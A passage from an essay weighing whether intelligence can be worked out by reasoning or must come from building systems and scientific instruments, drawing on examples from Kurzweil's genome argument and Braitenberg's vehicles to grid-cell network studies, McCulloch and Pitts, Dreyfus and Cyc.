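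A bigger problem for Kurzweil is that the genome is a short description only for something that already has what a cell has. A fertilised egg starts with the machinery to read a genome, and the laws of chemistry account for much of how proteins fold and tissue forms. A programmer starts with neither, so a program that did the same job might have to be much longer than 25 million bytes. It might also be much shorter, if most of what the genome specifies has nothing to do with intelligence.

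Deutsch made a similar argument from a smaller part of the genome. He wrote that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for this ability must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A critic in the LessWrong discussion replied that intelligence might need four components, of which chimpanzees have three. The small genetic difference would then show only that the fourth component is small, and nobody at the time had built a machine with the other three.

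Even if a short description exists, it may be very hard to find. The number of possible programs of 25 million bytes has about 60 million digits. Two puzzles posted on LessWrong in 2022 show how little the length of a program reveals about the difficulty of discovering it. The first was a file of numbers produced by a short program, which started with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5 and worked its way along the list:

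- If the next two numbers, *x* and *y*, were both between −2 and 2, it added *xy* + 1, *x* − *y* and *y* − *x* to the end of the list.
- Otherwise, it took only the next number and added half of it to the end.

Readers worked out the rule in two days. The author then posted *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, with a file from a program of similar length and complexity, and expected nobody to solve it. The author explained that the first puzzle had been too easy because each number depended in a simple way on one or two earlier ones.

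The genome calculation is therefore good evidence that the brain grows from compact rules, but weak evidence that anyone can find those rules by reasoning. Evolution produced them by trial and error over billions of years. Kurzweil himself expected researchers to find them with data from brain scans.

### How much evidence a reasoner needs

The fourth argument is that people badly underestimate how much they could learn from evidence they already have. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a story about a world in which the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and the pattern turns out to be a grid containing 4,194,304 bits. A second grid arrives ten years later, and then a third. The grids are frames of a video from another universe. By the third frame, physicists have worked out that the video shows objects in five-dimensional space, and they have good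 but incomplete equations for the objects' motion.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein was far from using evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He concedes that one bit of data can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. But 20 bits could be enough to pick one theory from a million equally likely ones, and a single picture contains millions of bits.

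In *Einstein's Speed*, from the same month, Yudkowsky used Einstein as a historical example. Einstein studied the laws that physicists already had and asked what kind of law of gravity would fit the same pattern, rather than beginning with new observations of the planets.

But bits are useful only when rival theories predict different ones. Yudkowsky himself says that a repeated message adds nothing, and neither does a bit unrelated to the question. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, examines what an observer could learn from the apple. According to Newton, all masses attract one another with a force that weakens as the square of the distance. But two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than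 three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each apple billions of times as hard.

To explain the fall with Newton's law of gravity, the observer would have to assume that something off screen is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple. It would be simpler to assume that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. The video also can't show how gravity depends on distance. Over a drop of one metre near the Earth's surface, gravity strengthens by about one part in three million, which no webcam could detect.

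Physicists had to find or create situations in which the theories' predictions differed. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in a laboratory using a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance, shielded from draughts and vibrations. The evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory came from centuries of observations of Mercury and from photographs of stars during an eclipse. titotal also tricked readers by asking them to deduce general relativity from pictures of an apple and some grass. Both were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

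Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that he claimed only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, not believe it. One LessWrong contributor added that Einstein's theory might look as simple as Newton's to a mind that knew enough geometry. But considering a theory is of little use while it is only one of an enormous number of candidates.

In the story itself, people have enough evidence to narrow the field but need new evidence to choose between the remaining theories, as Moore's theorem about sealed machines would suggest. After the first grid, the best minds in the world work for years and are left with two rival theories, the five-dimensional space and a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that changes step by step according to fixed rules). The first 128 bits of the second grid rule out every leading version of the automaton, and the third grid forces a major change to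 the equations of motion.

An art project has since tried something similar on a small scale, using a European spacecraft orbiting Mars to transmit a simulated alien message for the public to decode. The European Space Agency reports that an American father and daughter, Ken and Keli Chaffin, solved it in June 2024, revealing a simple image of five amino acids. According to Gizmodo's *Father-Daughter Duo Cracks Coded 'Alien' Signal From Mars*, the work took them a year, and people still disagree about what the message means. The artist and the decoders were all human and knew the same chemistry, which real aliens might not know.

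Researchers who study intelligence have far more evidence than three frames of video. They have records of human and animal behaviour, a century of psychology and a great deal of neuroscience. Anyone who thinks hard enough about this evidence could plausibly work out some principles of intelligence already. But much of the evidence may be redundant. A thousandth frame of the apple adds almost nothing to the first twenty, and another thousand ordinary conversations may add just as little to our understanding of how people think.

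### Is intelligence like momentum or like fitness?

The reasoning-first view works best if there is something fairly simple to find. In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned this assumption, which he called "realism about rationality", by comparing two scientific concepts. Momentum is mass multiplied by velocity, whatever an object is made of, and the total stays the same when objects collide. Evolutionary fitness is just as useful to biologists, but nobody can calculate it from a few simple traits, because it depends on an animal's whole body, all its genes and its environment.

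Ngo thought that intelligence was more like fitness, because human minds, animal minds and trained neural networks are all messy. He later added that some concepts stop making sense when taken to an extreme. For example, a perfectly fit organism would presumably live for ever and have unlimited offspring. That idea is not helpful in biology, and the idea of perfect rationality might be no more helpful in the study of intelligence.

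Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI, replied that fitness is a poor example of something that resists mathematics. It has a reasonably exact definition, the expected number of descendants, and biologists use it in mathematical models of evolution. Kosoy agreed that brains are messy but did not think this ruled out a simple theory. Physics can describe which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely, even though nobody expects it to provide an equation for the coastline of Africa. A theory of intelligence would cover all possible minds in the same way, with the human brain as one complicated case.

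Another contributor objected that algorithms get more complicated as they get better. The ordinary way to multiply two square tables of numbers, each with *n* rows, takes about *n*³ steps. Mathematicians have found methods that take about *n*^2.8 and *n*^2.4 steps, but each is harder to describe than the last. Kosoy thought there would be a theory either way, because mathematicians could either find and understand a best method or prove that there is an endless series of better and more complicated ones. But if intelligence is like the second case, good designs might be extremely hard to find, and people could understand intelligence in general long before they could build much of it by design.

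Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that intelligence probably was more like fitness, but that this mattered less than Ngo supposed. Biologists can't write down an animal's fitness, but they would still want the theory of evolution. Demski's example of what they have built on the concept of fitness was kin selection, the theory of why animals help their relatives. In its simplest form, a gene for helping spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two animals are related, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *c* is the number the helper gives up. For full siblings *r* is ½, so the gene spreads if helpers give up one offspring each to let a sibling have three more, because 1.5 is greater than 1.

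Anyone can derive this rule with pen and paper, but finding *b* and *c* for real animals takes fieldwork. If a theory of intelligence turns out to be similar, researchers could work out its laws by reasoning but would have to measure the quantities in them. One critic of Demski doubted that such a theory would be much use to engineers, who can build on physics because its predictions are so precise. Demski answered that computer security experts don't have exact models of attackers either. They look for arguments that rest on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true.

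Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe a wider version of the same disagreement. Intelligence realists believe that a single process underlies all intelligence, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approach it. Legg and Hutter's definition fits this view because it combines a system's success in many settings into one score. Pluralists think that there are many kinds of intelligence, that each makes sense only in its own surroundings, and that no common scale exists.

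The pluralists' main example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking how far and in which directions it has walked. An ant that walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north is 50 metres from its nest, and can return in a straight line. This method works well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where it is better to use landmarks. Pluralists conclude that there is no best way to navigate. Realists reply that all navigators face the same abstract problem and solve it in different ways. Pluralists answer that the shared problem exists only in the mind of the person studying the navigators.

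This example favors the realists. Sailors used the same method for centuries when they were out of sight of land, and the geometry is the same for a ship as for an ant. A theorist could discover the method without having seen a ship or an ant. But the theorist would need to know something about ants and deserts to know that ants use it, or that it suits deserts better than forests.

Another problem for pluralism, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge, is that if every strategy that helps a creature survive counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. Realists, however, can't prove their own view by pointing to the success of AI. AI models improve in a regular way as they get larger, which realists see as progress towards a universal process and pluralists see only as better scores on particular tests. If the pluralists are right, researchers could still find many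 principles by reasoning, but they would have to study each kind of mind in its own surroundings to know which ones applied.

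## The case for building systems and testing them

Moore's theorem limits what anyone can learn about a sealed machine from outside, but someone who only wants to copy its behaviour needs just one mechanism that works. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg called this difference the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention in *Vehicles* (1984), a short book of thought experiments about toy cars. *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's introduction to a simulation of the cars, explains that guessing a mechanism by watching what it does is much harder than creating one that does the same thing.

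### Toy cars that seem to have feelings

One of Braitenberg's cars has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two rear wheels. Each sensor is wired to one motor, which runs faster when the sensor receives more light. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left. The left sensor receives more light and drives its wheel at 6 centimetres a second, while the right sensor drives its wheel at 4. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel goes faster and the car swings right, away from the lamp. With wheels 10 centimetres apart, it turns by about 11 degrees a second. If the wires cross, the car turns towards the lamp at the same rate and speeds up as it approaches. Braitenberg remarked that the car with uncrossed wires seems cowardly and the one with crossed wires aggressive.

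Two more cars result if light slows the motors instead of speeding them up:

| Wires | Effect of light on the motors | What the car does near a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| same side | speeds them up | turns away, then slows as the light fades |
| crossed | speeds them up | turns towards the lamp and rams it |
| same side | slows them down | turns towards the lamp and stops in front of it |
| crossed | slows them down | slows down, turns away and drives off |

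Anyone who knows the wiring can work out each car's behaviour in a minute. Explaining the behaviour just by watching is harder, because two of the cars turn towards the lamp for opposite reasons, and an observer might explain either with a map, a memory or a desire. The cars are also a reason to be cautious about the first step of the four-step argument, because behaviour that looks complex may have a very simple cause.

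But Braitenberg made invention look easier than it usually is. He chose the wiring first and then described what it did. Engineers usually start with an ability they want and have to look for a mechanism that produces it, and nobody found it easy to invent a machine that could hold a conversation. Even a successful inventor finds only one mechanism that works, and the brain may use another. The law is a good reason to build things if any working mechanism will do, but a weaker one if the goal is to explain the brain.

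### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton helped found the modern study of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more reward. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that take advantage of more computing power eventually beat designs based on human insight by a large margin.

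He thinks this happens because researchers usually plan as if their computing power were fixed. The obvious way to improve a program is then to add what people know about the subject, which works for a while. But computing keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. A method that can use the extra computing overtakes one that depends on its designers' knowledge.

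Sutton's examples include chess, where many researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. But the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied mainly on searching through enormous numbers of moves. In speech recognition, statistical methods that learned from recordings beat programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing power.

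Sutton agrees with supporters of the instruments-first view that the contents of minds are endlessly complex. But he concludes that researchers should stop trying to describe this complexity and instead build methods that can find and capture it. "We want AI agents that can discover like we can," he wrote, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. On this view, nobody has to copy the contents of a mind from a brain or work them out by reasoning. Someone still has to think of a good way to search or learn, so a supporter of the reasoning-first view could accept Sutton's conclusion and look for a theory of learning.

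Sutton is not sure that large language models vindicate his argument, although they get better with more computing. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. Training them on text also puts in human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Later models partly fit his expectation, because their developers now add a long stage of reinforcement learning after training on text.

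Better algorithms also matter. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower on the index, 137 to 149, because o3 had gained more from reinforcement learning. The comparisons are rough, since the tests used different settings.

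These results show that computing power alone doesn't explain the progress, and Sutton never claimed that it did. The ideas that helped were about how a system should learn rather than what it should know, and reinforcement learning is a general method of the kind he recommends.

Researchers mostly find out which of these ideas work by trying them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a simple model of this process. The rate of progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is the amount of research labour and *C* is the computing available for experiments. Doubling the labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, and doubling the computing alone speeds it up by 37%, but doubling both doubles the speed. The exact exponents are assumptions, but the model still illustrates why supporters of the building-first view expect researchers who rely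 on pure reasoning to struggle, since without experiments they accumulate ideas without learning which ones are any good.

### Machines made without a map of the brain

By late 2026, AI systems could write software and solve scientific problems. Radar Digital reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find flaws in the encryption that protects the internet, and that Google DeepMind had used it to turn thousands of scientific papers into code that a computer can verify. AI systems also help develop their successors. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli put the share below half, arguing that the company would also have bought more computing power to test the extra ideas.

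Developers built these systems without scanning a brain or having a finished theory of intelligence. This is the best evidence for the building-first view, and strong evidence against the four-step argument as a claim about what people need to build intelligent machines. Kassan's pessimism about human-level AI was understandable in 2006 but looks much less justified now.

Defenders of the instruments-first view can answer that AI researchers had already borrowed the important ideas from neuroscience. Their best example is the convolutional network, which made computers good at recognising images. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons responded to an edge at a particular angle in one place, and others to an edge at that angle anywhere in a small area. In 1980 the computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima designed a network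 that alternated layers of units modelled on these two types of neuron. Yann LeCun and colleagues later trained related networks to read handwritten digits.

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. In a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, a layer with one unit per pixel would need 100 million weights if every unit connected to every pixel. If each unit connects only to a square of 5 by 5 pixels, and all the units share their weights, the layer needs 25 weights.

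Hubel and Wiesel needed electrodes to make their discovery, which gives some support to the view that instruments must come first. Their recordings suggested the idea of shared weights, but an engineer might have arrived at it without them by noticing that an edge looks the same wherever it appears.

Reinforcement learning owes more to animal behaviour than to the inside of the brain. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike watched cats learn to escape from boxes, and noticed that they repeated actions that had worked. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn in proportion to how much an outcome surprises them:

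change in prediction = learning rate × (reward received − reward predicted)

If a bell has always come before food, and a light then starts to appear with the bell, an animal learns little about the light because the bell already predicts the food. Sutton and Andrew Barto extended this idea to predictions that change from moment to moment. A chess program can then learn from a move that makes its prospects worse, without waiting until it loses. In the 1990s, neuroscientists noticed that certain dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys signal something very like the error in Sutton and Barto's equations, so a theory from computer science explained their recordings.

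Samuel Gershman, who studies learning in both brains and machines, concluded in a 2024 essay that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers but that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. By contrast, Anthony Zador and colleagues had called neuroscience an essential driver of progress in AI in 2023. They proposed a research programme called NeuroAI, whose central test is to build artificial animals that handle the physical world as well as real ones. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam.

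Gershman has the better account of the systems that exist now. But Zador and colleagues were mainly making a prediction, which Gershman's history can't refute. They argued that language and games are recent human specialities, while the skills all animals need to move about and survive have evolved over more than 500 million years. Engineers may still have a lot to learn from brains about those skills.

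### Does a working system explain anything?

The main objection to the building-first view is that a person can build a system that works without understanding intelligence. Braitenberg understood his vehicles because he had chosen every wire, but nobody chooses a neural network's weights. After building a network, its developers still have to do the harder work of analysing it, which is the purpose of interpretability.

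If a neural network and a brain face the same problem, training and evolution may find similar solutions. If so, the network could serve as a model of the brain that researchers can alter and rerun as often as they like. Two projects have tested this idea, one by predicting human choices and the other by trying to reproduce a pattern of brain activity.

Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues built a model of human choices, which they introduced in *Centaur* (2024) and published in Nature in 2025. They collected 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices, and wrote out each person's session in ordinary English. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, by training it further on these sessions to predict what each person would choose next.

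The team tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the option the person chose. The average was about 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments, and about 56% for Llama before fine-tuning. These are geometric averages, which penalise confident mistakes heavily. Centaur also still predicted choices well when the experiments were changed, for example when a story about magic carpets replaced one about spaceships. Its internal activity matched recordings of human brain activity more closely after fine-tuning.

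The team presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls this a category error, because Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism that could produce it. The paper argues that greater accuracy would bring Centaur closer to a unified model of behaviour, not of thought. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also objects to treating Centaur's match with human choices as a sign that it thinks as people do. It adds that anyone interpreting a fine-tuned model's performance has to look carefully at its training data.

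Other critics looked for tasks on which Centaur and people would differ. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory and found that it could repeat up to 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of a task with an instruction to always give the same answer. Centaur often did not follow the instruction and still gave the answers that people had given in the original experiment. This suggests that it partly relied on patterns in the data instead of working out what the task required.

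The critics are right that Centaur isn't a theory of the mind. It doesn't explain human choices at any of Marr's three levels, since even the top level requires a reason why a computation is the right one. But it can help people find a theory. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues asked another language model what strategy people might be using and turned its suggestion into a simple formula. They then looked for choices that Centaur had predicted correctly and the formula had not, and used them to improve the formula until it predicted choices about as well as Centaur did. The final version, which anyone can read, describes people as combining two rules, counting the favourable ratings and trusting the most reliable expert.

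Centaur was useful here because it showed how much of people's behaviour was predictable, and so how much the simple formula left unexplained. The researchers had to work out the explanation themselves, with help from a second model.

### Grid cells in 11,000 networks

The other project concerns grid cells, which neuroscientists discovered in rats in 2005. As a rat explores a room, each grid cell becomes active at many separate places, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. The cells come in groups called modules. Cells in one module have the same pattern, shifted by different amounts, and each module has its own spacing.

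Most researchers think that grid cells help with path integration, which is how a desert ant keeps track of its position from its own movements. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why the cells' arrangement suits this job. In a simple example, an animal moves along a line of positions and has one module of three grid cells and another of five. At each step to the right, each module activates its next cell, returning to the first after the last. The two modules repeat the same combination only after 15 steps, so eight cells can distinguish 15 positions. Place cells, another type of neuron involved in navigation, are each active in one or a few places, and the animal would need 15 of them if every position had its own. The rule for updating the grid cells is also the same at every position.

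Several teams trained artificial networks on path integration and found units that resembled grid cells. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reported in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that triangular patterns developed in networks whose units could not have negative activity, and they explained this mathematically. If grid cells really appear whenever a network learns path integration, then researchers have discovered why brains have them by building networks.

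To check how often this happens, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings for their 2022 paper, *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. Each network received a starting point and a series of velocities in a simulated square room 2.2 metres wide, and had to calculate the resulting position. A network passed if its average error was below 10 centimetres. The researchers then measured how closely each unit's activity resembled a grid cell's, and counted a network as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored highly enough.

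The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) reports that nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those developed anything like grid cells. Even this figure overstates how often such cells emerge, because the researchers focused on settings close to those that had worked for earlier teams.

Whether grid cells appeared depended mostly on how the network had to report its position. They did not appear when it gave ordinary coordinates, or a distance and a direction. Nor did they appear when it used output units that were each active around one place, with activity fading smoothly with distance. They appeared when each unit also had a ring of suppressed activity around its place, but only for certain ring shapes. In one search through 1,086 training runs, only one run did as well as the best shape. Two runs with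 the same settings but different random starting weights failed.

Real place cells don't have such rings, and many of them are active in several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave each output unit several places of varying sizes, the networks still learned to track their position, but the grid cells disappeared. The researchers concluded that earlier teams had, in effect, built grid cells into the task. They also noticed that some earlier papers described one formula for the output units but used another in their code, and that the formula in the code was essential.

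In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied that grid cells had appeared exactly where their theory predicted. But Schaeffer's team had trained networks that met the theory's conditions, and most of them had not developed grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues responded in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), where they suggested that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

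In their review of the dispute, Dorrell and Whittington say that sensitivity to settings is not a decisive objection, since the brain may have the right settings. They are more troubled by the unrealistic output units. But they think the field now largely agrees that networks reliably develop grid cells if they have to do path integration, represent position accurately and obey biological limits such as low activity. To get several modules, as in real brains, the measure of accuracy must also reward a network for separating positions it still confuses, not for pushing apart those it can already distinguish.

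This answer is less secure than the review first suggested. Its peer reviewers objected that the experimental evidence linking grid cells to path integration was weaker than the text implied, and Dorrell and Whittington agreed to tone it down. In some trained networks, units with striped patterns do the path integration, and the network can manage without its grid cells. In the leading theory of the brain's circuit, the grid cells do the path integration. A network can therefore learn the right task and develop the right patterns but use a different mechanism.

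Good predictions of brain activity don't rule this out. An earlier team had reported that networks of this type predicted recordings from a mouse's brain nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that some networks scored well only because their activity was more varied, which made it easier to fit statistically to the recordings. They found that networks with more varied activity did tend to score higher, but cautioned that this evidence was preliminary.

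The argument over grid cells took a decade, but it shows what researchers can learn by building systems. Nobody could raise 11,000 rats with differently designed brains to see which developed grid cells, so researchers instead changed one requirement at a time in artificial networks. They found that the need to represent position efficiently does not explain grid cells on its own, although some theorists had thought it did.

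But they knew what to look for because other people had recorded from rats. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the 2022 study, told the McGovern Institute that training a network first and then checking its solution against the brain is more informative than reproducing a known result. Schaeffer's team thinks it highly unlikely that anyone would have predicted grid cells from trained networks alone. Theorists working by hand came closer. Dorrell and Whittington note that before grid cells were discovered, some theorists had proposed that the brain represents space with a repeating pattern, although they expected squares instead of triangles.

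## Did attempts to reason out intelligence fail?

Theorists partly anticipated grid cells, so reasoning about brains sometimes works. The second step of the four-step argument is that reasoning about intelligence has nonetheless failed. People who say so usually have AI's early decades in mind. David Auerbach recalls in Nautilus that a professor opened a course by telling students that the history of AI "is a history of failure". But a failed project is evidence against reasoning only if its members relied on reasoning and failed because of it.

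### Neurons as logic

The proof that a network of simplified neurons can produce any behaviour someone can fully describe comes from McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They did no new experiments for it, but they drew on other people's. Physiologists had found that a neuron either fires or doesn't, that several impulses must reach it within about a quarter of a millisecond to make it fire, and that a signal takes more than half a millisecond to cross a synapse. McCulloch and Pitts reduced this to five assumptions:

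- A neuron fires fully or not at all.
- It fires only if a fixed number of its synapses are active at nearly the same time.
- The only delays that matter are at synapses.
- One active inhibitory synapse is enough to stop a neuron from firing.
- The connections never change.

"A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" (1943) assumes that the structure of a neural network doesn't change over time. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts knew that this was false, because animals learn. They showed that a fixed network with loops can do whatever a network with changing synapses does, but insisted that this equivalence was not "a factual explanation" of learning.

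Under these assumptions, a neuron works like a statement that is true or false at each moment. A neuron that needs two impulses at once computes "and", one that needs a single impulse computes "or", and an inhibitory synapse supplies "not". Their example was an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, but if it stays there it feels cold. Let *H* and *C* stand for the firing of a heat receptor and a cold receptor, and let time *t* advance by one synaptic delay per step. These two rules produce the illusion:

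- feel heat at *t* if *H* fired at *t* − 1, or if *C* fired at *t* − 3 but not at *t* − 2
- feel cold at *t* if *C* fired at both *t* − 2 and *t* − 1

Anyone can turn the rules into a wiring diagram. But McCulloch and Pitts pointed out that different wiring would produce the same illusion if the receptors worked differently than assumed, so the diagram is only one possible explanation.

Their work did badly as a theory of the brain. According to the philosopher Piccinini (2004), it simplified neurons heavily even by the standards of the time and made no testable predictions. Most neurophysiologists ignored it, and its inventors made no direct use of it in their later laboratory work. But von Neumann used the method to design computer circuits in 1945, and the mathematician Stephen Kleene developed it into the theory of finite automata, the kind of machine in Moore's theorem. *The Computational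 Theory of Cognition* credits the idea with helping to start AI and computational neuroscience, but says it also gave people unwarranted confidence that they understood the basic workings of nervous systems.

### What the frog's eye upset

The usual story is that recordings from frogs overturned this logical picture of the brain. McCulloch and Pitts were on the team that made those recordings and published the results in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959).

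Physiologists had been recording from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve for about twenty years. Using small spots of light, they found that some fibres responded when the light came on, some when it went off and some at both times. Most people assumed that the eye sends the brain a rough copy of the image. Lettvin's team doubted this after thinking about how frogs live. A frog will starve among food that doesn't move, but will leap at any small thing that moves like an insect. If the eye exists to serve this way of life, spots of light are a poor test of what it does.

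The team therefore placed a metal hemisphere, 14 inches across, around the frog's eye and used magnets to move shapes over its inner surface. They found four main types of fibre. One type responded to sharp edges, whether moving or still, another to moving edges, and a third to dimming. The fourth type, which the team was tempted to call "bug perceivers", responded to small, dark, rounded objects. These fibres did not respond to changes in the lighting, or to a colour photograph of flowers and grass when the researchers waved it about. They responded strongly when the researchers moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and both moved together.

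Jerome Lettvin later recalled that Pitts took the result hard, because he had expected logic to play the central part in the brain. But the recordings couldn't refute the 1943 proof, which is about what simplified networks can do. They did damage a theory that Pitts and McCulloch had published in 1947, about how a brain recognises a shape whatever its size. Lettvin and colleagues wrote that frogs probably don't use the processes it described. They added that the theory was meant to explain a kind of recognition that frogs don't have, and credited it with "set[ting] the question" for their own work.

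This case supports the instruments-first view less than it seems to. The electrodes were essential, because nobody could have deduced the four types of fibre. But although the team preferred a new type of electrode, they found that ordinary ones picked up much the same fibres. The main change since the experiments with spots of light was the question, which the team reached by thinking about what a frog needs to see. They also thanked Oliver Selfridge, whose experiments with pattern-recognising machines had helped prompt the study.

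### From Dartmouth to the General Problem Solver

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave AI its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which requested funding for ten people to work together for two months. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They hoped to make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including language, abstract concepts and machines that improve themselves. They thought existing computers might be too slow and small to match many of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs.

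The most impressive program at the 1956 meeting came from Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw. It could prove theorems in logic. They followed it with the General Problem Solver, which was meant to use the same strategy on any problem:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and find a difference.
2. Choose an action that reduces differences of that kind.
3. If the action isn't possible yet, make it possible by treating that as a new goal.

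Newell and Simon illustrated the strategy with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car needs a new battery, so the parent's new goal is to get one from a garage, which requires telephoning first.

The strategy drew on observation as well as reasoning. Ohlsson (2012) explains in *The Problems with Problem Solving* that Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while solving problems. They traced each person's steps, inferred the rules the person seemed to be following, and wrote those rules into a program. They accepted the rules as an explanation only if the program solved the problem the same way the person had.

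Ohlsson concludes that Newell and Simon's search for general strategies failed. The General Problem Solver could solve puzzles, but someone had to tell it which differences mattered and which actions reduced them, and that was often the hard part. The number of possible solutions also multiplied with each step. With ten choices at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step sequences. Newell and Simon also proposed that people solve unfamiliar problems by imagining possible actions and using rules of thumb to decide which to pursue. Ohlsson still regards this idea as central to the psychology of problem solving, though seriously incomplete.

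In 1957 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such optimism in a 1965 report and a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that everyday skill doesn't consist of following rules, because a rule is useful only to someone who can tell when it applies. If telling when it applies takes a second rule, then one must also be able to tell when the second rule applies, and so on without end. A strong chess player sees at once which part of the board matters, without checking every move. Dreyfus therefore expected programs that did well on tidy puzzles to fail in ordinary life, where almost any fact might be relevant.

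He was largely right about programs made of hand-written rules, but he did no experiments and scanned no brains, so it is awkward to cite him in support of the four-step argument. He reasoned from the work of philosophers such as Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and from published reports on people and programs. If his critique shows that one attempt to reason out intelligence failed, it also shows that reasoning could explain the failure.

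Dreyfus was less successful when his claims went beyond rules. In 1965 he wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to one. He later thought that neural networks escaped some of his objections, but he expected that they would need something like a human body and human needs to generalise as people do. Language models have since learned a great deal about everyday life from text alone.

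### Five million facts

Cyc was the most determined attempt to give a machine common sense by hand. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, and his team wrote facts and rules in formal logic so that a program could draw conclusions from them. For example, Cyc could work out that the author of *Ulysses* was less than eight feet tall, because it had the facts that James Joyce wrote the book and was human, and a rule about the maximum height of humans.

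Most everyday rules have exceptions. Cats have four legs, but some have lost one in an accident. The programmers had to write the exceptions as well as the rules, so the work kept growing. Nautilus reported that Cyc had 5 million assertions after more than 25 years, and that Lenat thought it would need 100 million to reason as a person does. At that rate, the remaining 95 million would have taken over 450 more years. Later counts ran to tens of millions, but Cyc never came close to human reasoning. In 2003 Lenat announced that Cyc had predicted the 2001 anthrax attacks six months before they happened. It had also suggested that Al Qaeda might use trained dolphins to bomb the Hoover Dam.

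Cyc failed if the goal was a machine with common sense. But it is a poor test of the reasoning-first view, because Lenat didn't believe there was a short, elegant theory of thought to find. His approach resembled that of the experts in Yudkowsky's parable, who type in more sums. His team relied on introspection, writing down what they could notice themselves knowing. Kassan's studies of experts suggest that people know a great deal that they never notice.

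### Was symbolic AI pure reasoning?

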